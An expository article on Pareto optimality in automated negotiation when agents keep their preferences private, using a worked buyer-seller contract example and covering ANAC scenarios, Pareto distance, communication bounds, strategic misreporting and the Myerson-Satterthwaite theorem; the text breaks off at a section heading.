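# Pareto Optimality in Automated Negotiation When Agents Do Not Know Each Other's Preferences

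## What makes a negotiated deal Pareto optimal

Automated negotiation is the exchange of offers between software agents that act for different parties and look for an agreement that all of them will accept. It has been used in electronic commerce and electric power distribution, and since 2010 researchers have entered their agents in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). The 2025 contest, described in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026), included a job hunter negotiating a salary and a number of office days. The 2011 scenarios included two people with different tastes choosing groceries together, and an electricity distributor bargaining with a large customer over cuts in consumption at peak times.

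A negotiated deal is Pareto optimal when no other available deal would be better for one agent without being worse for the other. Two agents can agree on a deal that isn't Pareto optimal because each normally knows what its own side wants but not what the other side wants.

### Offers, utilities and taking turns

A negotiation covers one or more issues, each with a list of possible values. An offer picks one value for every issue and becomes a deal once the other side accepts it. The set of all offers is the offer space. Its size is the product of the number of values for each issue, so it grows quickly as issues are added. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) gives examples from the 2011 competition. A laptop sale with three issues of three values each has 27 offers, while the electricity negotiation, with five possible cuts in each of eight time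 slots, has 390,625.

An agent compares offers by means of a utility function, a rule that gives each offer a number showing how much the agent values it. In most work the rule is a weighted sum over the issues. The agent scores each value of an issue separately, multiplies the score by a weight that reflects how much the issue matters to it, and adds up the results:

u(o) = w₁·e₁(o₁) + w₂·e₂(o₂) + … + wₙ·eₙ(oₙ)

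Here oᵢ is the value that the offer o gives to issue i, eᵢ is the agent's score for that value (usually between 0 and 1), and wᵢ is the issue's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The formula assumes, for example, that a long warranty is worth the same to the buyer whether the goods come early or late. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues note in *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) that such simplifications save computation but almost always reduce expressiveness. Dave de Jonge, who wrote *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), studies harder cases, in which no explicit formula exists and an agent has to solve a time-consuming problem to find out what an offer is worth to it.

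The reservation value is the utility an agent gets if the negotiation fails. An agent should reject any deal worth less to it, and a deal that gives every agent at least its reservation value is individually rational. Agents often have to estimate this value, though textbook examples treat it as given. The competition's job hunter negotiates with several employers in turn, so its reservation value with the current one depends on what the later ones will agree to. Some of the agents entered in 2025 acted as if no further deals would follow. RUFL, one of the winners, built a tree of possible later outcomes and used probabilities to estimate their average value.

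*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the alternating offers protocol as the standard for two agents. They take turns, and on its turn an agent either accepts the last offer or makes a new one, until a deadline. For three or more agents, a "stacked" version lets each agent in turn accept the latest offer or replace it. The 2011 competition gave each pair of agents three minutes of real time. In some scenarios it also reduced the value of a deal as time passed, multiplying both utilities by dᵗ, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline and d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Both agents knew the issues, the values and the discount factor, but not each other's utility function, or even how the other ranked the values of a single issue.

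### Domination and the Pareto frontier

Write u for the utility function of one agent and v for that of the other. An offer p dominates an offer o if

u(p) ≥ u(o) and v(p) ≥ v(o), with at least one of the two inequalities strict.

An offer p dominates an offer o if p is at least as good for both agents and better for at least one. An offer is Pareto optimal if no offer in the offer space dominates it. Equivalently, whenever one agent prefers some other offer, the other agent prefers the present one. The Pareto frontier is the set of utility pairs (u(o), v(o)) of the Pareto-optimal offers. Authors often draw it as a line through those points, though with a finite offer space there is usually no offer on the line between neighboring points.

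An offer is weakly Pareto optimal if no other offer is strictly better for every agent. Every Pareto-optimal offer meets this weaker condition, but so do some dominated offers. Suppose a buyer cares only about early delivery and a seller strongly prefers a short warranty to a long one. Early delivery with a long warranty is weakly Pareto optimal, because no other offer is better for the buyer. But it is dominated, since a short warranty would help the seller without hurting the buyer. A method that guarantees only weak Pareto optimality may therefore produce deals like this one.

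Both definitions extend to agents that cannot rank every pair of offers. *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (2012) defines an offer as not Pareto optimal if at least one agent strictly prefers some alternative and every other agent either likes that alternative at least as much or cannot compare the two. When agents have utility functions, they can compare any two offers, so this reduces to the ordinary definition.

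### Nine offers for one contract

For example, a buyer and a seller might have to settle the delivery date (early, middle or late) and the warranty (long, middle or short). The buyer wants early delivery and a long warranty, with weights of 0.8 on delivery and 0.2 on warranty. The seller wants late delivery and a short warranty, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. On each issue, an agent scores its favourite value at 1, the middle value at 0.5 and its least favourite at 0. Early delivery with a middle warranty is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 to the buyer and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the seller.

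| Delivery / warranty | Buyer | Seller | Sum | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early / long | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| early / middle | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | yes |
| early / short | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | yes |
| middle / long | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | no |
| middle / middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | no |
| middle / short | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | yes |
| late / long | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | no |
| late / middle | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | no |
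| late / short | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes |

The rows run from the buyer's best offer to its worst, so we can find the frontier by going down the list and keeping an offer only if it gives the seller more than every offer kept so far. (If two offers tie for the buyer, the one the seller prefers goes first.) This keeps early/long, early/middle and early/short. It drops middle/long and middle/middle because an offer the buyer likes more already gives the seller 0.8. It then keeps middle/short and, at the end, late/short. The search takes one sort and one pass, but it requires both utility columns, and each agent has only its own.

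Early/short dominates middle/middle, giving both sides 0.8 instead of 0.5, even though middle/middle looks like the natural compromise because it is halfway on each issue. None of the other nine offers dominates middle/middle. Moving from middle/middle to early/middle would leave the seller 0.1 worse off, and moving to middle/short would leave the buyer 0.1 worse off.

Suppose each side has a reservation value of 0.3, perhaps because each could do business elsewhere on poor terms. Four offers remain individually rational: early/middle, early/short, middle/middle and middle/short. Three of these are Pareto optimal. Early/long is also Pareto optimal, but the seller would reject it, so in practice the offers of interest are those that are both Pareto optimal and individually rational.

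### Fairness and total welfare are separate matters

Pareto optimality does not depend on how evenly the two sides share the benefit. Early/long is Pareto optimal even though it gives the buyer everything and the seller nothing, while middle/middle gives equal shares but is dominated. A Pareto-optimal deal also does not necessarily improve on every dominated deal. The seller would much rather have middle/middle, worth 0.5 to it, than early/long, worth 0.

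The offer with the highest total welfare, the sum of the two utilities, must be Pareto optimal, since any offer that dominated it would have a larger sum. But a Pareto optimal offer need not have the highest total welfare. In the table, early/long is on the frontier with a sum of 1.0, no higher than the sum of middle/middle.

A Pareto optimal deal can have a low total utility or unequal shares. A scenario from the 2011 competition, which Baarslag and colleagues call Nice or Die, has a single issue with three possible outcomes, worth (0.16, 1), (0.3, 0.3) and (1, 0.16) to the two agents. The middle outcome is the "nice" one and the other two are selfish. All three are Pareto optimal, because moving from any one to another hurts one of the agents. But the selfish outcomes have a total utility of 1.16, and the nice one only 0.6. Pareto optimality does not determine whether the agents should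 choose a selfish outcome for its higher total or the nice one for its equal shares.

Whether a deal is Pareto optimal also depends on which offers the designers of the negotiation allow. The competition did not let agents agree to toss a coin between the selfish outcomes. If it had, each agent would get 0.58 on average from the coin toss, nearly double what it gets when both are nice, and the nice outcome would be dominated.

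To pick out one point on the frontier, researchers need a further principle. The usual benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash, which is the offer that maximises the product of the agents' gains over their reservation values:

(u(o) − r) × (v(o) − s)

where r and s are the two reservation values, and only individually rational offers are eligible. As long as some offer leaves both sides with a gain, the winner is Pareto optimal, because an offer that dominated it would have a larger product. In the contract example with both reservation values at 0, early/short wins with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, well ahead of early/middle and middle/short at 0.36.

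Some authors leave out the reservation values, as Vente and colleagues do when they define the Nash solution as the offer that maximises the plain product of utilities. This makes no difference when failure is worth 0 to both sides, but otherwise it can give the wrong deal. Suppose the buyer has a rival supplier whose contract is worth 0.75 to it. Its gain from early/short is then only 0.05, so the product of gains is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, compared with 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 for early/middle. The Nash solution therefore moves to early/middle, as one might expect when the buyer has a strong alternative. Maximising the plain product would still give early/short.

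The offer with the largest product of utilities stays the same when one agent's utilities are rescaled, but the offer with the largest sum can change. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, because an agent whose utilities are all ten times larger ranks the offers in the same way and makes the same choices. Multiplying the buyer's column in the table by ten moves the largest sum from early/short to early/long, which now totals 10 against 8.8 for early/short. It also multiplies every product by ten, so the Nash solution does not change.

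The Nash rule is one of several possible benchmarks. In Nice or Die the products are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.16, so the rule produces a tie between the two selfish outcomes. (Nash's theory assumed a continuous set of possible utilities, as when lotteries are allowed, which rules out ties.) Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another common benchmark, the target is the Pareto-optimal offer that gives both agents the same fraction of the best they could hope for. In Nice or Die that is the nice outcome.

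### Price haggling and trading across issues

A buyer and a seller are negotiating only the price of a used car. The seller will not accept less than 6,000 euros, and the buyer will not pay more than 10,000. Every price in that range is Pareto optimal, because any change that helps one side hurts the other.

The buyer and seller can still waste value by failing to reach a deal when any price strictly between 6,000 and 10,000 would have left both better off. They can also waste it by agreeing late. In the competition's laptop scenario, the discount factor was 0.424, so a deal struck halfway to the deadline was worth only about 65 per cent as much to each side as the same deal at the start.

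This happens because the two sides want opposite things on price, but two sides negotiating a single issue don't always have opposed preferences. Two colleagues choosing a meeting day may settle on Monday although both would have preferred Tuesday. When the agents are opposed on every issue, as in the contract example, a deal can still be dominated because they care about the issues to different degrees.

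If a middle/middle deal changes to an early delivery date, the buyer gains 0.4 and the seller loses 0.1. If the warranty then changes from middle to short, the buyer loses 0.1 and the seller gains 0.4. Each change alone leaves one side worse off, but together they leave each side 0.3 better off. In this kind of trade across issues, called logrolling, each side gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more.

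A little algebra shows when such trades exist. On each issue in the example the seller's score is 1 minus the buyer's, so the sum of the two utilities works out as

u + v = 1 + (0.8 − 0.2)·e(delivery) + (0.2 − 0.8)·e(warranty)

where e is the buyer's score on the issue. Each coefficient is the buyer's weight minus the seller's. The sum is largest when the buyer gets its way on delivery and gives way on warranty. If both agents had the same weights, the coefficients would vanish, every offer would have a sum of exactly 1, and all nine would be Pareto optimal. Two issues would then behave just like one price.

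The same reasoning gives the frontier. Starting from its favourite offer, early/long, the buyer should make the concessions that lose it the least utility for each unit the seller gains. It should shorten the warranty first, because each step lowers its utility by 0.1 and raises the seller's by 0.4. It should concede on delivery only once the warranty is short, because each delivery step lowers its utility by 0.4 and raises the seller's by 0.1. This path runs through early/middle, early/short and middle/short to late/short, which are the other four Pareto-optimal offers. A buyer that does not know the seller's weights cannot work out this order, and if it concedes a little on both issues, it leaves the path.

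*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models over many turns of conversation, includes a similar case from the bargaining game Deal or No Deal. Two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first agent values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at 0. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. There are 24 ways to hand out all the items, and only three are Pareto optimal. In all three, the first agent takes every book and the second takes the hat. Both agents value the balls equally, so moving a ball from one agent to the other shifts 2 points without changing the total. The three deals are worth (6, 10), (8, 8) and (10, 6), as the first agent gets zero, one or two balls. One negotiation can therefore contain both kinds of problem, since the agents can miss a joint gain on the books and the hat, while any gain on the balls is the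 other agent's loss.

Whether agents negotiate issues together or separately also matters. If the buyer and the seller settle the delivery date first and the warranty afterwards, they bargain over only one issue at a time, and splitting the difference twice takes them to middle/middle. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) compares three procedures for agents with a deadline: bargaining over all issues as one package, bargaining over them separately but at the same time, and bargaining over them one after another. When the agents know each other's preferences, the package deal gives each agent at least as much utility as either of the others. Bargaining over issues one after another also delays the deals on later issues, which reduces their value. The analysis assumes that agents play optimally, and real agents may well do worse with a package because there are so many more possible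 offers. Most work on automated negotiation nevertheless assumes that each offer covers every issue.

Opposition measures how strongly two sets of preferences conflict. Baarslag and colleagues define it as the distance from the ideal point (1, 1), where both agents would get everything they want, to the nearest possible outcome. In the contract example, the nearest outcome is early/short at (0.8, 0.8), so the opposition is 0.283. With equal weights on both issues, the nearest outcome would be (0.5, 0.5) and the opposition 0.707. In Nice or Die, the opposition is 0.840.

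### Pareto distance and what it hides

Researchers need to know how far a deal falls short as well as whether it does. For this they mostly use Pareto distance, the distance in utilities from a deal to the nearest point of the Pareto frontier. For a deal o it is the smallest value, over all Pareto-optimal offers p, of

√( (u(o) − u(p))² + (v(o) − v(p))² )

This is ordinary straight-line distance on a chart with one agent's utility on each axis. The formula printed in Baarslag and colleagues multiplies the two differences under the root instead of squaring and adding them. That must be a misprint, because multiplying them would put the outcome (0.16, 1) at distance zero from the ideal point, while their table lists the opposition in Nice or Die as 0.840, which is what the ordinary formula gives.

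Early/short dominates middle/middle and lies √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424 away from it. Early/middle and middle/short are closer, each at a distance of √(0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.412, so the Pareto distance of middle/middle is 0.412. In each of these two closer deals, one agent would be worse off and would refuse to switch. Pareto distance therefore measures the gap to the frontier, which is not always the size of an improvement that both agents would accept. Measuring to the line drawn through the frontier points, instead of to the points themselves, gives 0.364, so it is worth checking which version a paper uses.

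The average of this distance over all offers is a property of the negotiation problem, before any agent has said anything. For the contract example it is 0.218. Baarslag and colleagues list it for the eight scenarios of the 2011 final:

| Scenario | Issues | Offers | Opposition | Mean distance to frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice or Die | 1 | 3 | 0.840 | 0.000 |
| Laptop | 3 | 27 | 0.160 | 0.295 |
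| Company Acquisition | 5 | 384 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| Grocery | 5 | 1,600 | 0.191 | 0.492 |
| Amsterdam Trip | 6 | 3,024 | 0.223 | 0.254 |
| Camera | 6 | 3,600 | 0.219 | 0.450 |
| Car | 6 | 15,625 | 0.092 | 0.136 |
| Energy | 8 | 390,625 | 0.445 | 0.149 |

The seven scenarios with several issues all have dominated offers, and the one with a single issue has none. Opposition is a poor predictor of the risk of a dominated deal. Car and Energy have nearly the same mean distance from the Pareto frontier, though preferences conflict little in Car and considerably in Energy. In Grocery and Camera, the offers are scattered far from the frontier, so an agent that picks at random among its acceptable offers will probably pick one far from it.

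Pareto distances depend on how the utilities are scaled. Halving all the buyer's utilities in the contract example doesn't change what the buyer wants, but it reduces the Pareto distance of middle/middle from 0.412 to 0.224. Rescaling can also change how deals compare. Middle/long and late/middle are both 0.412 from the frontier before the halving, but 0.224 and 0.335 from it afterwards, so late/middle looks worse. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) makes a similar objection to measuring lengths along the frontier, because the result depends on the scale and is "hence meaningless". It suggests stretching the two axes before measuring, so that each agent's extreme point is equally far from the origin.

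The competition's convention that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 only partly makes distances comparable across scenarios. In Company Acquisition, every offer gives both sides at least 0.5, so all offers fall in the upper-right quarter of the chart. Stretching the range from 0.5–1 to 0–1 would double every distance and raise the mean from 0.121 to 0.242, about the same as in Amsterdam Trip. A low mean distance in Company Acquisition may therefore be weak evidence of the agents' skill.

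Pareto distance also doesn't measure how a deal divides utility between the parties. Early/long has a distance of 0 and middle/middle a distance of 0.412, though a seller would clearly prefer middle/middle. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) therefore also reports the distance to the Nash bargaining solution. Early/long is 0.825 from that solution and middle/middle is 0.424. One agent in the paper's tournament, RandomCounterOfferParty, made a deal in every session at an average Pareto distance of only 0.045, but its own average utility was 0.440, while its opponents' was 0.957.

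Failed negotiations cause the most trouble, because there is no deal to measure. In the same tournament, HardlinerParty had a Pareto distance of 0.507, several times that of most other agents, apparently because half its sessions failed and not because it made bad deals. It reached agreement in 49.6 per cent of sessions and had an average utility of 0.496, so if a failure counts as 0, each of its deals must have been worth 1 to it, the maximum. Another deal can dominate such a deal only by also giving the hardliner the maximum, so nearly all its deals must have been on the frontier or close to it. Each failed session seems to have entered the average at a distance of about 1, which would account for almost all of the 0.507.

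ConcederParty failed in 3.6 per cent of sessions. By the same calculation, those failures account for about 0.036 of its distance of 0.047, and its deals for only 0.011. RandomCounterOfferParty never failed, so its entire distance of 0.045 comes from dominated deals. Excluding failed sessions would also be misleading, since the hardliner would then have a distance near zero despite failing half the time. A Pareto distance is hard to interpret without the agreement rate and the rule for counting failures.

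## Why agents keep their preferences private, and what that costs

The buyer and the seller face two barriers to finding the Pareto frontier of their contract that someone who can see the whole table does not. The informational barrier is that each agent has only its own column of utilities, so neither can recognise a dominated deal, even if both are honest. The strategic barrier is that an agent may get a worse deal if it reveals its column, which gives it a reason to withhold or falsify it.

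### What an agent can't see in its own column

Suppose the buyer and the seller are about to sign middle/middle, worth 0.5 to each. The buyer prefers four other offers: early/long, early/middle, early/short and middle/long. The seller also prefers four other offers: early/short, middle/short, late/middle and late/short. Only early/short is on both lists, and neither agent can identify it from its own list alone.

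The buyer can't even tell from its own utilities whether such an offer exists. If the seller had the same weights as the buyer, all nine offers would be Pareto optimal and middle/middle would be as good a compromise as any, but the buyer's utilities would be unchanged. To know which case it is in, the buyer needs information from the seller, even if only what it can infer from the seller's offers.

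An agent's own column may also be wrong, because it is only an estimate of what the agent's user wants. Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, lists the effort of learning one's own preferences among the reasons full disclosure is often impractical. A user who took ten seconds to judge each of the 390,625 offers in the electricity negotiation would need 45 days of nonstop work. In practice a designer would ask the user for some weights and scores and use a formula to calculate a value for each offer.

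If an agent's formula for its user's preferences is wrong, the agents can agree on a deal that is Pareto optimal on their own figures but dominated under the users' real preferences. Suppose the buyer's agent swaps its user's weights, putting 0.2 on delivery and 0.8 on warranty. These happen to match the seller's weights, so all nine offers, including middle/middle, are Pareto optimal on the agents' figures. But early/short would have given the user 0.8 instead of the 0.5 from middle/middle, and the seller would have gained as well.

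### How much the agents would have to tell each other

Even two truthful agents must exchange some information to establish that early/short is Pareto optimal. For each of the other eight offers, at least one agent must confirm that it doesn't prefer that offer to early/short. The seller must do this for early/long and early/middle, which the buyer prefers to early/short. The buyer must do it for middle/short and late/short, and either agent can do it for the remaining four.

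Segal proved that there is no general shortcut. The proof imagines an all-knowing outsider who proposes a deal and must convince everyone that it is individually rational and weakly Pareto optimal. When the agents could have any preferences at all, the least the outsider can announce is a division of the other offers between the agents, each of whom then confirms that nothing in its share is better than the proposal. With two agents and X possible outcomes, counting failure as one of them, this takes

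X − 2 + log₂(X + 1) bits.

For the contract, X is 10, which gives 11.5 bits, or 12 rounded up. Naming one of the ten outcomes takes 4 bits, and one agent's complete ranking of them takes 22.

A simple procedure comes close to this minimum. The seller marks each of the nine offers as acceptable or not (9 bits), and the buyer names its favourite among the acceptable ones or walks away (4 bits). The result is weakly Pareto optimal, because the seller would have marked any offer that was better for both as acceptable, and the buyer would have picked it. If both reservation values are 0.3, the seller marks six offers and the buyer picks early/middle, which is worth 0.9 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller.

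Most of this difficulty arises because the agents can refuse a deal. Segal notes that if they had no right to refuse, one of them could simply choose the outcome. The buyer would choose early/long, which is Pareto optimal, without learning anything about the seller, who would be left with nothing.

The amount of communication grows in proportion to the number of offers. For the electricity negotiation it is about 390,643 bits, or 49 kilobytes, which a computer can send easily. Segal also considers two agents who bargain over L yes-or-no issues, where each knows which answer the other prefers on every issue but not how the other trades the issues off. The bound in that case, in bits, is one less than the number of ways to choose half of the issues. With 30 issues that is about 155 million bits, or 19 megabytes, and with 50 it is about 16 terabytes. Sending 19 megabytes is also easy, but an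 agent can't produce that much information if its user has to supply the underlying judgements.

These figures are for verifying a deal that someone already knows. Finding the deal can take far more communication. In one of Segal's examples, two managers have to pick two workers for a task. One manager needs a pair who share a language, and the other needs a pair from its own list. Anyone who knew a suitable pair could prove it by naming the two workers. But if the managers have to search for one, the communication required grows in proportion to the number of workers.

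With side payments, the Pareto-optimal choice is the one with the highest total value, and the agents can split that total with money. Nisan and Segal (2006) proved in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that any procedure that finds this choice must also reveal prices that support it, even if all the agents are truthful. Prices support a choice when each agent would pick it after looking only at the prices and its own utilities.

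Suppose the buyer and seller in the contract example measure utility in the same currency. Early delivery is priced at 0.5 more than late delivery, and a long warranty at 0.5 more than a short one, with middle values at 0.25. The buyer will pay for early delivery, worth 0.8 to it, but not for the long warranty, worth 0.2. The seller will sell early delivery, which costs it 0.2, but would rather not provide the long warranty, which costs it 0.8. Both choose early delivery and a short warranty without seeing each other's utilities.

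Two prices are enough here only because the utilities are weighted sums. If agents can have any preferences over combinations, each combination needs its own price. Dividing L items between two agents then takes 2^L − 1 numbers, as many as a full description of one agent's valuations. With 30 items, that is over a billion numbers.

The argument relies on cases where every division is equally good, such as when the buyer and the seller have the same weights. If the prices then differed from the buyer's utilities by more than a constant, one of the two would prefer another deal to the proposed one. The prices must therefore match the buyer's utilities up to a constant, so announcing them would disclose all of the buyer's preferences. Nisan and Segal show that for every valuation one agent might have, the other might have one that makes every division equally good.

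Accepting a less than perfect result doesn't help much in general. Two agents can secure at least half of the highest possible value by giving all the items to whichever agent values the full set more. Nisan and Segal proved that to guarantee more than half, the agents must exchange a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items.

Agents need to exchange much less information when their preferences have a known structure. If the items are identical, agents can come as close as they like to the best total value with a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. If valuations add up across items, one price per item is enough. Most negotiation research studies similarly easy cases, since it assumes weighted sums. Each electricity agent, for example, could describe its preferences completely with 40 scores and 8 weights. In scenarios like these,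 agents could send all the information in an instant if they were willing to, so its volume doesn't stop them from finding the frontier.

### What an agent risks by being open

In the procedure where the seller marks acceptable offers, the seller got a utility of 0.4 by marking them honestly. If it had marked only offers worth at least 0.8 to it, the buyer would have picked early/short and the seller would have got 0.8. If it had marked only middle/short and late/short, the buyer would have taken middle/short, which is worth 0.4 to the buyer, above its reservation value of 0.3, and the seller would have got 0.9.

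But exaggerating a limit is risky. If the buyer had a rival offer worth 0.5, it would take that offer instead of middle/short, and the seller would get only its reservation value of 0.3, even though early/short would have given both sides 0.8. The seller can't rule this out, because it doesn't know the buyer's reservation value either.

*An agent architecture for multi-attribute negotiation using incomplete preference information* (Jonker, Robu and Treur, 2007) distinguishes the fear that the other side will use an agent's preferences to get a better deal from motives outside the negotiation, such as privacy. Segal adds the worry that others may abuse the information in later dealings. A supplier that keeps asking for late delivery may be revealing that its factory is full, which its competitors would like to know. A job hunter who gives up a lot of salary for fewer office days may be revealing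 an illness or a sick relative. An agent could therefore have good reason to hide its preferences even if revealing them would not hurt it in the present deal. A trusted mediator is the classical remedy, but Jonker and colleagues doubt that an agent in an open electronic market can tell whether a mediator is impartial or will keep the information private.

Their own system, a prototype for negotiating over cars that they developed with the Dutch telecom company KPN and others, lets each side choose how much of its preferences to disclose. The other agent uses what is disclosed and guesses the rest from the bids. The agreements in their experiments reached the Pareto frontier or came close to it, so disclosing a little can be enough. But they designed the system for cooperative negotiation, where a merchant cares about keeping the customer satisfied, and I would expect it to work less well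 between parties who will never meet again.

### Declaring preferences before the bargaining starts

The obvious fix is to have both agents state their preferences first and then compute a good deal from the statements. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied this idea in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. They add a "−1 phase" in which the agents simultaneously declare their private information. The agents then negotiate as if the declarations were true and settle on the deal with the highest product of declared utilities, in line with the Nash bargaining solution.

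In the contract example, with both reservation values at 0, truthful declarations lead to early/short. Now suppose the buyer declares weights of 0.3 on delivery and 0.7 on warranty. The highest product is then 0.26, for early/middle, just ahead of 0.25 for middle/middle and 0.24 for early/short. The buyer really gets 0.9 and the seller 0.4. By pretending to care about the warranty, the buyer has won a longer one without giving up early delivery. The seller can tell the mirror-image lie, claiming to care mostly about delivery. The results, with the buyer's true utility first, are:

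| | Seller truthful | Seller lies |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer truthful | early/short (0.8, 0.8) | middle/short (0.4, 0.9) |
| Buyer lies | early/middle (0.9, 0.4) | late/long (0.2, 0.2) |

When both agents lie, each appears to care most about the issue it cares about least, so the procedure favors each agent on that issue. They agree on late/long, which four other offers dominate. When only one agent lies, the deal is still Pareto optimal, and the lie only moves utility from the honest agent to the liar.

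An agent does better by lying than by telling the truth if its opponent is honest, but worse if its opponent also lies. If the agents had only these two declarations to choose from, there would be an equilibrium in which each lies a third of the time. Both would then lie in one negotiation in nine, and that negotiation would end on late/long.

A lie like this also requires a good idea of the other side's preferences. If the buyer had claimed a weight of only 0.6 on the warranty, the outcome would have stayed at early/short. If it had claimed 0.8, middle/middle would have had the highest product, and the buyer's utility would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.5.

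Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples come from the blocks world, a standard test problem in which agents rearrange stacks of blocks. In one example, each agent needs eight operations to reach its goal alone, but a joint plan reaches both goals in eight operations total. One role takes two operations and the other six, so the agents toss a coin for the roles, and each saves four operations on average.

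One agent then declares an easier goal, which it could reach alone in two operations. It would apparently never agree to do more than two, so the only acceptable plan gives it the short role. It saves six operations and the other agent saves two, so the total saving is still eight. The lie works because the only arrangement that meets both the declared goal and the other agent's goal also meets the liar's real goal.

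When agents divide up errands, such as letters to deliver, an agent that hides a task has to do it itself. In a large class of these problems, hiding a task therefore doesn't benefit the agent, though *The case of the lying postman* reports cases where it does.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also studied agents that know each other's goals but not how much the other values reaching them, like two cars at an intersection. An agent that declares a lower worth gets a smaller share of the work, but if both declare too low a worth, they can't agree. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare two rules for when both agents declare that their goals wouldn't be worth pursuing alone. The strict rule ends the negotiation immediately in failure, while the tolerant rule lets it continue.

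Suppose two agents each value their goal at 5 and would need 8 operations to reach it alone, but a joint plan would achieve both goals in 8 operations total. Under the tolerant rule, they can split the plan and gain 1 each. Under the strict rule, they lose that gain, but they also have less incentive to understate. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found the strict rule more stable and the tolerant rule more efficient.

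Game theorists call a procedure incentive compatible when telling the truth is each agent's best choice as long as the others do the same. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could construct such a procedure for private worths but not for private goals, the case closer to an ordinary negotiation over several issues.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

For one very simple negotiation, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no such procedure can be fully efficient. The premises are:

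1. A seller owns a single indivisible object, and a buyer may buy it for money.
2. Each agent knows its own value for the object but not the other's. The two values are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere in an interval that both agents know (with a positive probability density throughout).
3. The two intervals overlap, so it isn't certain in advance whether a sale would be worthwhile.
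4. Both agents are risk neutral, and an extra unit of money is always worth the same to them.
5. Each agent acts in its own interest, given what it believes about the other.
6. Taking part is voluntary. Once an agent knows its own value, it must expect to gain or at least break even, though it may still lose in particular cases.
7. Nobody outside adds money, so the seller receives what the buyer pays.

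Under these premises, no procedure transfers the object exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. If the buyer values it more and they fail to trade, the outcome is dominated, as in the used car example.

The theorem covers every possible way of bargaining, including long exchanges of offers, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can build an equivalent procedure in which the agents report their values privately to a coordinator, who works out what each would have done in the game and carries out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. It is therefore enough to prove the theorem for procedures in which agents report truthfully.

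The proof shows that a truthful procedure must let the agents gain from their private knowledge, and that efficient trade doesn't create enough value to cover those gains. Suppose both values are uniform between 0 and 1. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value v gets the object whenever the seller's value is below v, which happens with probability v. A buyer whose value is higher by a tiny amount δ could also report v and gain δ × v more than the first buyer. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure must leave the second buyer at least that much better off than the first.

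Adding up these steps from 0 to v shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain v²/2 more than a buyer with value 0. Because participation is voluntary, a buyer with value 0 can't expect a loss. The average of v²/2 over all buyers is 1/6, so buyers must expect to gain at least that much on average. By the same argument, sellers must also expect at least 1/6. Together the agents must expect at least 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply at least 1/6.

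The proof requires that values can fall anywhere in the interval. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with probability one half. A fixed price of 2, with a sale only if both are willing, is then efficient, because the only worthwhile sale is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and both accept that price. If every value in between has even a slight chance of occurring, the impossibility result holds again.

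### How much value splitting the difference loses

The theorem shows that some loss is unavoidable, but not how much. For uniformly distributed values, the exact minimum comes from a game that the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed. The buyer and the seller name prices simultaneously, and they trade, at the average of the two prices, only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

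If both agents named their true values, the game would be efficient, but neither has a reason to. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value s asks for ⅔s + ¼, and a buyer with value v bids ⅔v + 1/12.

The buyer's bid is a best response to the seller's asking prices, which are spread evenly between ¼ and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid b slightly, it gains v − b on each extra trade with a seller who asks for about b. But it also pays half of the increase to every seller who asks for between ¼ and b and would have traded anyway. The gain and the cost balance when v − b = ½(b − ¼), which gives b = ⅔v + 1/12.

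Together, the two formulas imply that the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. For example, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for 0.517 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.483, so they don't trade, although a price of 0.5 would have given each a gain of 0.1.

The buyer's value exceeds the seller's by d with density 1 − d, so the expected gain under perfect trade is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. In the equilibrium, the agents trade only when d is at least ¼, and integrating from ¼ to 1 gives 9/64, about 84 per cent of the possible gains. They lose the other 16 per cent by missing 7 out of every 16 worthwhile sales, which are the ones with the least to gain.

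Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that in this case no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game without outside money can achieve more than 84 per cent of the possible gains. A profit-seeking broker who controls the trade would do worse. The broker's most profitable policy is to allow a sale only when the gap is at least ½, which cuts the expected gains to 1/12, half of what is possible.

### Efficiency before, during and after

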